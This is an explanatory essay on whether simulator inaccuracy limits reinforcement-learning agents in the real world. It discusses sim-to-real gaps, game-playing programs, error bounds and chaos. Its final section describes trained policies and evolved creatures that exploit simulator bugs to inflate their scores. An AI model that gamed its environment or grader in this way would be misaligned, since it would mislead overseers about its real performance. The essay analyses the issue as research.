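# Is the accuracy of simulators a main bottleneck on AI agents acting in the real world?

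## What does it mean to train an agent in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. An agent here means any system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and affects what happens next, such as a robot, a driverless car or a program that operates a web browser. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and today this is usually a neural network. During training, the designers score the result of each action with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

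A policy may need millions of attempts before it works, so most of its practice takes place in a simulator instead of the real world. A simulator is a program that takes the agent's action and computes what the agent observes next. Once the policy does well there, the designers copy it to the real machine. How well it performs on that machine depends partly on how closely the simulator resembled the real world, and researchers disagree about how much.

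### One training loop

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.8-metre-tall humanoid robot whose running policy was trained entirely in simulation. A lighter version of the robot then ran 100 metres on a real athletics track in 14 seconds, with no further training.

The policy receives 63 numbers fifty times per simulated second. Seven of them encode the command, which specifies how fast to go, how fast to turn, and whether to stand, turn on the spot, walk or run. The other 56 give the tilt and rotation of the torso and the angle and speed of each of 17 joints, as the robot's own sensors would report them, along with the policy's previous action. The policy outputs 17 numbers, a target angle for each joint. A simple controller converts these targets into motor torques, and the physics program simulates the body's motion for four time steps of five milliseconds each.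 The resulting angles and tilts go into the next observation.

Each step also produces a reward. The largest term rewards matching the commanded speed, and a smaller one rewards heading in the right direction. Other terms penalize bringing the feet within 20 centimetres of each other, touching the ground with anything but a foot, and using too much motor power. A fifth of the weight is for how closely the movement resembles motion-capture recordings of people. Designers choose these terms by hand, and their choices vary. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) got two other humanoids walking with fewer than ten terms.

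Huang and colleagues ran 32,768 copies of the robot at once on eight graphics cards. After each short stretch of simulation, the learning algorithm compared the result of each action with the prediction of a second network, the critic, and shifted the policy slightly towards the actions that did better than predicted. The copies then continued with the revised policy. Ten thousand such rounds took about 15 hours. Easier tasks take far less time. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

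### Why the trials rarely take place on hardware

Early in training, a humanoid robot mostly falls over. With a real robot, falls break things, so laboratories hang it from a gantry, which limits where it can go and pulls it around as it learns. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi et al., 2025) lists two further obstacles. Some rewards are hard to measure outside a simulator. For example, a program can read a simulated robot's true speed directly, but a real robot has no sensor that measures it. Someone also has to pick the robot up after each fall.

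Training on a real robot also takes much longer than training in a simulator. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) cites a walking policy for a four-legged robot that took 1.2 billion steps of practice. That much practice would take one real robot about four and a half months of uninterrupted walking, but it took a day in a simulator.

Robots can still be trained in the real world. Smith and colleagues taught the same model of robot to walk from scratch, on real ground, in 20 minutes and about 20,000 steps. Hu and colleagues started with a small humanoid (56 centimetres, 3.4 kilograms) and a policy trained in simulation, then doubled its walking speed with 20 minutes of real practice, while a robot arm held it up and reset it after failures. These robots are light or stable, unlike a full-size humanoid. But the results show that the need for a simulator depends on how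 much practice the learning algorithm needs.

### The simulator as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, for the running robot every arrangement and motion of its body and the ground beneath it. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here the 17 target angles. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters once the present state is known. $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The aim is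 a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted sum

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

A robot's sensors never capture the full state, so a complete description also includes a rule for how states produce observations. A simulator is a second process, $\mathcal{M}_s$, that stands in for the real one, $\mathcal{M}_r$. Its transition and observation rules approximate the real ones. Engineers write these rules from physics or, in a learned world model, a neural network learns them from recordings.

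The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in the two. With $\psi$ for any performance score, measured the same way in both places, Da and colleagues define it as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi).$$

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this gap in performance from the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. The mismatch can be large while the performance gap stays small. If a policy can walk on any floor from slippery to rough, it makes little difference that the simulator had the friction of a particular floor wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. A small performance gap also doesn't prove that a policy works well, since a policy that fails equally in both places has a gap of zero.

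Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by the part of the process in which they arise:

- Observation: the real sensors report something different from the simulated ones. Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Dust*, gave a lunar-style rover a depth camera. The simulated images were clean, while the real ones, taken over basalt gravel, were full of noise and holes.
- Action: the same command has a different effect. Many simulated motors respond instantly and real ones lag, which is why Huang and colleagues gave theirs a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds.
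- Transition: the world reacts differently to the same movement. Orsula and colleagues did most of their training on rigid ground, but on real gravel a rover's wheels slip and sink.
- Reward: the simulator scores the wrong thing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, who carry the scheme over to language-model agents, give the case of an agent trained only to get answers right and then deployed where each call to a tool costs time and money.

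### Fidelity, coverage and speed

People who call a simulator "good" may mean that its responses closely match those of the real system (fidelity), that it can present a wide range of situations (coverage), or that it runs many trials for a given amount of computing (speed).

A simulator's fidelity can be judged by several standards, which Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) rank by strictness in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. The strictest requires every sequence of events to be about as likely in the simulator as in reality. A weaker standard requires only that each policy of interest earn about the same total reward in both, $|V_\pi^{\text{real}} - V_\pi^{\text{sim}}| \le \epsilon$. The weakest requires only that the best achievable total reward be the same, which is too little, because two worlds can share that maximum and still reward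 quite different behaviour. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static fails the strictest standard badly but is perfect for an agent whose task doesn't involve the television. They conclude that accuracy matters in the states that relevant policies actually reach, and that matching everything else wastes effort.

A simulator can seem accurate and still fail to cover some situations. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions simulated communication networks that match average traffic but are inaccurate for rare bursts. A large number of trials does not guarantee variety either. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, describes a large simulated dataset in which many of the recorded movements cluster in one small region of space.

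The three conflict because detailed physics takes longer to compute. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer a four-legged robot through buildings, using one simulator that modelled the forces on the legs and another that just moved the robot to where its commanded velocity would take it. The simpler simulator generated ten times as much experience in less than half the time. Its policy reached the goal on all five test routes in a real office lobby, while policies from the detailed simulator succeeded 20% to 60% of the time. Five routes is a small test, and speed only partly explains the result, since the policies from the detailed simulator had adapted to errors in its physics. A detailed model may match reality no better than a coarse one if its details are wrong.

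Orsula and colleagues varied these properties one after another in an experiment where a rover had to follow a moving target across gravel. The figures are the rover's average distance from the target on the real surface, in centimetres.

| Training in simulation | Target at 5 cm/s | Target at 15 cm/s | Target at 25 cm/s | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed terrain, fixed physics | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 17 hours |
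| Varied physics, sensor noise and delays | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 17 hours |
| The same, with varied terrain | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 17.5 hours |
| The same, then practice on simulated particles | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 82 hours more |

Varying the simulator's properties during training, a technique called domain randomisation, brought most of the improvement with almost no extra computation. Simulating the ground as millions of separate particles brought almost no improvement and made the rover perform worse at the highest speed. This is weaker evidence against fidelity than it seems, because the particle simulation was so slow that only eight copies could run at once, compared with 512 in the earlier training. The policy therefore trained with more accurate physics but less variety, and Orsula and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety caused the poor result. They also tested only one policy for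 each training setup on real gravel, the median of five, and differences of a millimetre or two mean little.

### Two uses of a simulator

People sometimes disagree about how accurate a simulator must be because they want to use it for different purposes. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) recalls advising on a project to optimise a wireless network. Jiang proposed starting with a simulator, but a collaborator objected that modelling how the radio waves reflect would itself be a huge research project. It took them a while to notice that they meant different things by "simulator".

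The collaborator had in mind what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a simulator in which engineers train the same policy they will deploy on the real system. Jiang was thinking of a "vibe simulator", a cheap sandbox for checking that the whole procedure works, from collecting data to training to evaluating the result. The team throws away the policy it trains there and uses the debugged procedure to train the final policy on data from the real system. The sandbox lets the team rule out a procedure that fails there before spending months on it, though a procedure that works in the sandbox may still fail on the real system.

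Only the digital twin needs high fidelity. The vibe simulator instead needs to reproduce the restrictions of the real project. If the real network provides only a fixed set of old records, the vibe simulator must do the same, even though it could easily run fresh trials. Jiang applies this to an old dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that beat the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by jumping back to earlier points in the game at will. Whether that was cheating depends on the intended use. Jumping back is legitimate if the final policy will be trained in an accurate simulator, but it is worthless as a rehearsal for a real system that nobody can rewind.

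Jiang describes the digital twin as a near one-to-one replica, which seems too strong. The rover's policy was trained in simulation on rigid ground and then went straight to gravel, so its simulator was not a close replica. If a policy will be deployed, its simulator has to be accurate enough for the task, and the accuracy needed varies by task.

### What would make fidelity a bottleneck

A constraint is the bottleneck here if relaxing it, with the others held fixed, would improve real-world performance the most. To show that simulator accuracy is the bottleneck, one would have to replace the simulator with a more accurate one, keep everything else the same, and find a larger gain in real-world performance than any other change would produce. A large sim-to-real gap is not enough evidence, because simulating a wider range of conditions or using a better algorithm might close the same gap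 with less effort.

Besides simulator accuracy, there are four other main candidates for the bottleneck. The learning algorithm may make poor use of its experience. Computing power may be too limited; Seo and colleagues found that slow simulation often held back training on uneven ground. There may be too little real-world data to correct the simulator or to train without one. Such data are expensive, but they reflect real dynamics, as the overview *Physical AI* (2026) notes. Finally, the machine itself may be at its limit.

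Holding the others fixed is hard because a more accurate simulator uses more computing power. If it runs ten times slower, one can compare the two simulators over the same number of trials, which isolates the value of accuracy, or with the same total amount of computation, which shows whether the accuracy justifies the slower speed. Truong and colleagues tested something close to the second comparison. A more accurate simulator could give better results in the first comparison and worse results in the second, in which case the bottleneck is computing power.

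Hardware limits the sprinting humanoid's speed. At top speed its hip and knee motors work at about 99% of their maximum torque, and when Huang and colleagues raised that maximum in the simulator, the robot ran faster. The rover seems to be limited by its training algorithm. The policies in the table were trained with DreamerV3, which builds its own predictive model as it trains. When the target moved at 15 centimetres a second, the rover strayed 3.3 centimetres from it with DreamerV3 and 13.7 with PPO, a widely used algorithm. PPO had trained in the same simulator for five times as many steps. No change to the simulator made nearly as much difference as the change of algorithm.

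But the same rover's error at that speed rose from 3.3 to 9.2 centimetres when its depth camera was switched on. Orsula and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistically clean simulated images, which would make the simulator's fidelity the bottleneck for a rover that relies on a camera. They did not test this explanation by retraining the rover on more realistic images.

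## What is the argument that simulators hold agents back?

The argument begins with the cost of practice and runs as follows:

1. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a very large number of trials.
2. The real world cannot supply that many trials cheaply, quickly or safely.
3. So the trials take place in a simulator.
4. A policy is only as good as the world it practised in. It will do well in reality only as far as the simulator responds as reality would.
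5. For most of the world, an accurate simulator is impossible to build or too expensive to run.
6. So the quality of simulators sets the pace at which agents get better at acting in the real world.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions that need more support than the list gives them. Trials have to come from a simulator only if agents can't learn the skill without practice, but they can also learn from recordings of people or from text. Simulators are the bottleneck only if nothing else, such as the learning algorithm or the motors, limits the agent first.

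### Objections to each step

The number of trials in step 1 depends on the algorithm. Smith and colleagues got it low enough for a four-legged robot to learn to walk on real ground. An algorithm is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given skill. If algorithms keep becoming more sample-efficient, more agents can practise in reality, and simulator accuracy will matter less. So anyone who thinks learning algorithms are the real limit is rejecting step 1.

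Step 2 is about cost, which is high for robots. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that the language model GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) scraped from the internet, and that nobody has a comparable stock of robot data. People often collect robot data by teleoperation, steering a real robot through a task while a computer records it. The recordings suit the robot well because they come from its own body. But each one requires a robot and an operator, the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

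High costs don't settle the question, because a rich company may pay them. Koetsier (2026), in *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars*, reports that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world training data. Figure is also betting against step 3, because a robot that learns from recordings may not need a simulator.

Some evidence already supports that bet. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which trained partly on first-person video of people and on teleoperation recordings, can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Yet Vedder thinks imitation will not be enough. A model that only copies recordings never acts, so it doesn't have to learn what causes what, and people can't correct its mistakes by hand for every new task. Language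 models went through the same stage, and most of their training computation now goes into reinforcement learning. Vedder is confident that robots will follow and that their reinforcement learning will take place in traditional simulators built from real-world data, which would mean that recordings only postpone the need for a simulator.

Step 4 treats fidelity and coverage as the same thing. Taken strictly, it can't explain the rover's transfer from rigid ground to gravel or the success of domain randomisation. A weaker premise is consistent with both, that reality must lie somewhere near the range of conditions the policy practised on.

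Learned world models are the main challenge to step 5. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes several new companies that build them, including one founded by Fei-Fei Li and another by Yann LeCun. If a neural network can learn from video how a rope behaves, no engineer has to write down the physics of rope. But someone still has to gather recordings that show what happens when an agent acts, so some of the cost in step 2 remains.

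Step 6 can be false even if steps 1 to 5 are all true. The rover is an example, since changing its learning algorithm helped it more than any change to its simulator.

### Go, where the rules are the whole world

If inaccurate simulators hold agents back, agents should do extremely well wherever the simulator is exact. Board games are the best test, and the standard example is AlphaZero, the program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

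AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability $\mathbf{p}$ for each possible move, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has explored little so far. How often it ends up exploring each first move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the program knows the true result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

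$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network plays the next games, and its better searches give it better targets to learn from.

The program uses the rules of Go to work out the position after each move, tell when a game is over and score it. These rules are the simulator, and they contain no errors because a real game follows the same rules. In terms of a Markov decision process, the simulated transition function and reward are identical to the real ones. The board also shows the full state, so the simulator doesn't have to model sensors.

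An agent can practise a huge amount in a short time if its simulator is both exact and fast. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. Two people playing an hour a game without stopping would need about 2,400 years to play as many. AlphaZero then won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program that had trained for three days. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, it won 28 and drew the rest.

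The rules of chess don't determine how the other player will move. AlphaZero trained only against itself, but its skill carried over to games against Stockfish, which plays quite differently. The structure of chess helps explain why. One side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, so a plan that holds up against the best possible replies also holds up against worse ones. A program can therefore prepare for an unfamiliar opponent by practising against a strong copy of itself. Most dealings with people lack this structure. A sales agent that practises on copies of itself may not do well with customers, who aren't trying to defeat it and whose wishes it doesn't know.

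### When the rules have to be estimated

Programs like AlphaZero look ahead using known rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that this keeps such methods out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants, where nobody can write down the rules. Their program, MuZero, learns a substitute for the rules. One network turns what the program observes into an internal state. A second takes that state and a proposed action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third estimates good moves and the likely outcome. The internal states don't have to resemble a board or a screen, as long as the predictions used to choose moves are accurate.

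In Go, MuZero learned its own model of the game and slightly exceeded the strength of AlphaZero, which was given the rules. The model still worked well when the program searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On a set of 57 Atari video games, MuZero beat the previous records for average score, but searching longer helped much less. The benefit levelled off at around 100 explored lines of play, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be due to errors in the model.

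MuZero looks ahead without a simulator, using rules it has learned, but it learned them by practicing in the real games, which are programs that take little compute to run. The record-setting Atari version used 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at 60 frames a second. No robot has that many real trials to learn from, so MuZero does not refute step 2 of the argument, although it is sometimes taken to show that an agent can do without a simulator.

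A learned model also has a weakness that exact rules don't have. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They then took sequences of $h$ actions and compared the total reward the model predicted with the total reward the real game gave:

$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k} u_{t}^{k}\;\right|$$

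Here $r$ is the real reward at each step, $u$ is the predicted one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This error grew as a policy departed further from the one that had gathered the training data. The model was therefore least reliable for judging new ways of playing, which an agent must judge in order to improve. Planning still improved MuZero's play. He and colleagues found that the search tends to favour moves the policy already prefers, for which the model is more accurate. This protects the program from the model's errors but limits how much it can discover by planning.

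Anyone who builds a simulator from recordings faces the same difficulty. The recordings show what earlier policies did, but training is meant to produce a policy that acts differently. New trials in the real environment can supply what the recordings lack, but these are easy to run for Breakout and expensive for a robot in a kitchen.

Rules can also be precise and wrong. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) reports tests of networks that were trained in the style of AlphaZero on one board game, then moved to another game or a variant of the same one. Some played well immediately, especially when moved from a small board to a larger one. Others benefited from their earlier training after some practice in the new game. In a few cases, the earlier training did harm that further practice did not undo. These results don't show how often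 a flawed simulator would do lasting damage, because two board games can differ far more than a simulator differs from its target, but they do show that the harm from wrong rules varies greatly with which rules are wrong.

### Lee's case from chess to office work

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this argument in two articles for the newsletter Understanding AI. In the earlier one, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he responds to people who expect machines to surpass humans more generally because they did so in chess. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, and the best are now far stronger than any person. Lee thinks that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom draw the wrong lesson from this. He writes that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

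This gives a reason for step 5. People could write an exact simulator of chess without measuring anything because they invented the game. But a program can reproduce the behaviour of friction or customers only after someone has observed it, and a faster computer or better algorithm doesn't remove that need. One reader agreed but replied that a superintelligent system could get much better simulations out of the same data than human engineers do. That seems right, but it leaves a dispute about how much real-world data a given skill requires and how much of that data already exists.

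*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) uses the sim-to-real gap to explain AI's uneven progress. Over the past year, models have improved enormously at programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. Lawyers, architects and salespeople use them too, but their professions have changed much less. Lee illustrates the gap with robots. The company Figure trained one to walk in simulation, where it gathered years' worth of experience in a few hours, and the policy then worked on the real machine without changes. The same approach does badly at hammering a nail, because the forces between hand and hammer are hard to simulate. Where simulation fails, companies have to pay people for demonstrations or put a clumsy robot to work and let it improve, and both are slow.

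On this account, programming is like walking, or even Go, because the rules of Python determine exactly what a program will do. Skills from a training environment therefore carry over to real code. Mathematics became similar once laboratories began using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But most office work involves other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate, so Lee does not expect the massive disruption of other professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

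The pattern is real, but it has at least two possible explanations. Programming and mathematics have exact rules, and they also have easy, reliable ways to score an answer. Lean mostly contributes the scoring, since its check of whether a proof is valid becomes part of the reward. A training environment for an agent that drafts contracts can reproduce the word processor and files perfectly, and the agent may still learn little, because no program can determine whether a contract will hold up in a dispute five years later. One could say that the environment lacks a simulator of courts and counterparties, or that it lacks a grader. The difference matters in practice, since a panel of experienced lawyers might fix the grading without anyone simulating a court. Lee's comparison between professions can't separate the two explanations, because the fields that have progressed fastest have both advantages.

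### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that simulators hold agents back may mean quite different things.

The weak claim is that a simulator's accuracy matters for some tasks. One good example is enough to prove it, and hardly anyone who trains robots would deny it, but it isn't a reason to improve simulators before anything else.

The middle claim is that simulator accuracy is the main limit on agents in physical and social tasks, which involve handling objects or dealing with people. This is roughly Lee's position. For it to be true, a more accurate simulator would have to help these agents more than a better algorithm or more real-world data would. What Figure achieves with its billion dollars will partly test this. If robots become skilled with objects mainly by learning from recordings, the claim will be wrong about physical tasks, even if simulators remain poor.

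The strong claim is that simulators limit agents in general, including any route to AI with the full range of human abilities. It has roots in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Mind Children* (1988) expected machine intelligence to grow out of robots that had to cope with physical surroundings. In the modern version, reinforcement learning can now produce a strong player for almost any world that someone can program, so what is scarce is worlds worth practising in. Real robots are too expensive for training on the scale required, whereas virtual worlds are cheap to build and fill with learners. The tools for making these worlds, such as Epic Games' video-game software, would then be worth as much to AI development as the training methods and data of the leading laboratories. It would also follow that a system trained on text is skilled only with text, and that general AI will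 stay distant until agents learn in a realistic world, real or virtual.

Part of this argument has wide support. The researchers in O'Brien's article also believe that AI needs to learn about space and physical cause and effect, which text conveys poorly. But a system can learn about these things from recordings, as GPT-6 Astra did before it controlled a robot, so this doesn't show that AI needs simulators. The successes in mathematics also count against the strong claim. Its defenders can reasonably answer that in mathematics, as in Go, the symbols are the real world, but they would then be conceding that a large and valuable class of agents doesn't face the limit.

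The strong claim is also hard to reconcile with the argument it is supposed to extend. It depends on virtual worlds being cheap, but under step 5, accurate ones are impossible or too expensive. If realistic worlds are cheap, the shortage is due to neglect, and a few years of investment could end it. If only unrealistic ones are cheap, the game-maker's tools are much less useful than the claim implies, unless agents can learn what they need from inaccurate worlds.

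## How does a small simulator error become a large failure?

A simulator that is only slightly wrong at each step can still badly mispredict how well a policy will perform, because each error changes the situation in which the next one occurs. The sprinting humanoid took fifty actions a second, so errors could build up over the 700 steps of its 14-second run.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, bounds how far a policy's expected reward in a simulator can differ from its expected reward in the real world. It treats the simulator and the real world as Markov decision processes with the same states and actions. Suppose they also have the same rewards and differ only in their transition probabilities. Total variation distance measures that difference as the share of probability that would have to move to make the simulator's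 probabilities for the next state match the real ones. If a robot slips on 3% of its steps in the real world and 2% in the simulator, the distance is 0.01. Let $e$ be the largest such distance for any state and action.

The value of a policy, $V(s)$, is the discounted total reward it can expect from state $s$ onwards. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed

$$V_{\max} = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

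The real value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state: $V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s')$. The simulated value $\hat V$ obeys the same equation with the simulator's probabilities $\hat P$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a short proof that starts by subtracting one equation from the other. The difference splits into two sums:

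$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P - \hat P\big]V(s') \;+\; \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P\,\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

The sum containing $P - \hat P$ is the error that this step adds. The simulator misplaces at most $e$ of the probability, and moving it from the worst state to the best changes the average value by at most $eV_{\max}$. The other sum is the error from all later steps. It is an average, so it can't exceed $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest error at any state. Therefore $D \le \gamma e V_{\max} + \gamma D$, which rearranges to

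$$D \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Because $V_{\max}$ is itself $1/(1-\gamma)$, the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of steps that matter to the policy. The table gives the limit for a simulator with an error of one part in a thousand, $e = 0.001$.

| Discount factor | Steps that matter, roughly | Highest possible value | Error limit, simulation lemma | Error limit, Lobel and Parr |
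|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the simulator's estimate of the policy's value is off by at most a tenth of the range of possible values. With 0.999, values range from 0 to 1,000 and the lemma only guarantees an error of at most 999, which rules out almost nothing.

Some of this is slack in the proof, which lets the simulator misplace another 0.1% at every step even in runs that have already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which simulation and reality still agree, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. After 1,000 steps, at least 37% still agrees. This gives a limit of

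$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

and they show that no lower one is possible, because a very simple pair of worlds reaches it. In one world, a state pays 1 at every step forever. The other is the same except that each step carries a chance $e$ of dropping into a state that pays nothing, with no way back.

Suppose a walking robot never falls in simulation because the simulator leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each time step, of a fall from which the robot can't get up. At fifty time steps a second, the real robot would last 20 seconds on average.

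The limit doubles for a policy trained in the simulator. The simulator may underrate the policy that works best in the real world and overrate the one that scores highest in simulation, so that policy can fall short of the best by as much as the sum of the two errors. At a discount factor of 0.999, doubling the tighter limit gives almost 1,000 out of a possible 1,000, so the guarantee is again useless for a trained policy.

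### Feedback and chaos

These figures describe a worst case, in which every error points in the most harmful direction and nothing corrects it. Real cases are usually milder. For example, a robot whose foot lands a centimetre off can sense the result and adjust its next step.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each step adds a new error $d$ and multiplies the existing error by $k$:

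$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t + d.$$

Suppose that in each of three cases the simulator adds a new error of $d = 1$ millimetre at every step, and the existing error is multiplied by $k$. If feedback removes a tenth of the existing error at each step ($k = 0.9$), the total never exceeds one centimetre. If nothing corrects the existing error and it stays the same size ($k = 1$), the total reaches 10 centimetres after 100 steps. If each step magnifies the existing error by a tenth ($k = 1.1$), the total after 100 steps is 138 metres.

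An experiment with a robotic fish suggests that feedback can compensate for large simulator errors. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation for a soft fish with a single motor. The simulated water had no wake, and its force on the fish depended only on how fast the body was moving at that instant. The simulated motor followed commands almost perfectly and without delay, while the real one was weak and heavy and responded late. In an outdoor pool, the fish still came within five centimetres of a stationary target on 11 of 22 attempts. It continually received the target's position from an overhead camera, so it could correct its course. This feedback probably explains much of its tolerance for the simulator's errors, though varying the simulated physics during training may also have helped.

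In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, the gap between them after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

When $\lambda$ is positive, a small error in a simulator's state grows roughly in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$ over time $t$ (where $e$ is the constant 2.718…) until it is as large as the system allows. The growth rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measures it for a simulator by starting two copies in almost identical states, giving both the same commands and recording how fast they separate. If $\lambda$ is negative, the copies converge and old errors die away.

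Greater accuracy helps little when $\lambda$ is positive, because the time until the gap reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ is $\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 per second, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about seven seconds. Aljalbout and colleagues give atmospheric turbulence and complex fluid flows as examples, and note that even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run. They warn that a policy fitted too closely to one course of events may fail unpredictably when it starts from a slightly different state.

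An agent seldom needs to predict a chaotic system exactly, though. It can often succeed if its training covered a realistic range of disturbances and it can react before a deviation grows large. The fish swam through real eddies after practising in water that had none. Chaos does the most harm when an agent can't correct its action afterwards, as when it throws a die.

### Policies that profit from the simulator's mistakes

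Training can make this worse because it searches through a vast number of policies for the one with the highest simulated score, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because simulator errors inflate its score.

Suppose that 100 policies would all score 50 in reality, and that the simulator's scores are off by independent random amounts, typically 5 points, with equal chances of being too high or too low. The policy with the best simulated score will appear to score about 62 but will still score 50 in reality. If the search covers a million such policies, the winner will appear to score about 74. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but the top score among more policies tends to contain a larger error.

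Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average score over $n$ randomly drawn versions of the simulator, and $J(\theta)$ is its average over all possible versions. The bias can't be negative, even if the simulator's errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Muratore and colleagues also show that drawing more versions never increases the bias on average and generally reduces it, which is one reason domain randomisation works. But they assume that the real world is one of the possible versions. If every version has the same flaw, such as water without a wake, averaging over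 them doesn't remove it.

Researchers have encountered such policies for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from work on evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best performers with random changes. In 1994 Karl Sims used one to evolve virtual creatures made of connected blocks, including some that swam. The physics program used Euler's method, which assumes that the current rate of change stays constant until the next time step. This works well for ordinary motion, but errors accumulate when motion is fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly. The resulting errors added energy to the simulation, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

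In a later case, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing power by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. The search favored robots small enough to make the simulator less accurate because the resulting errors improved their scores. Reinforcement learning works differently from evolution, but it also favors whatever scores well.

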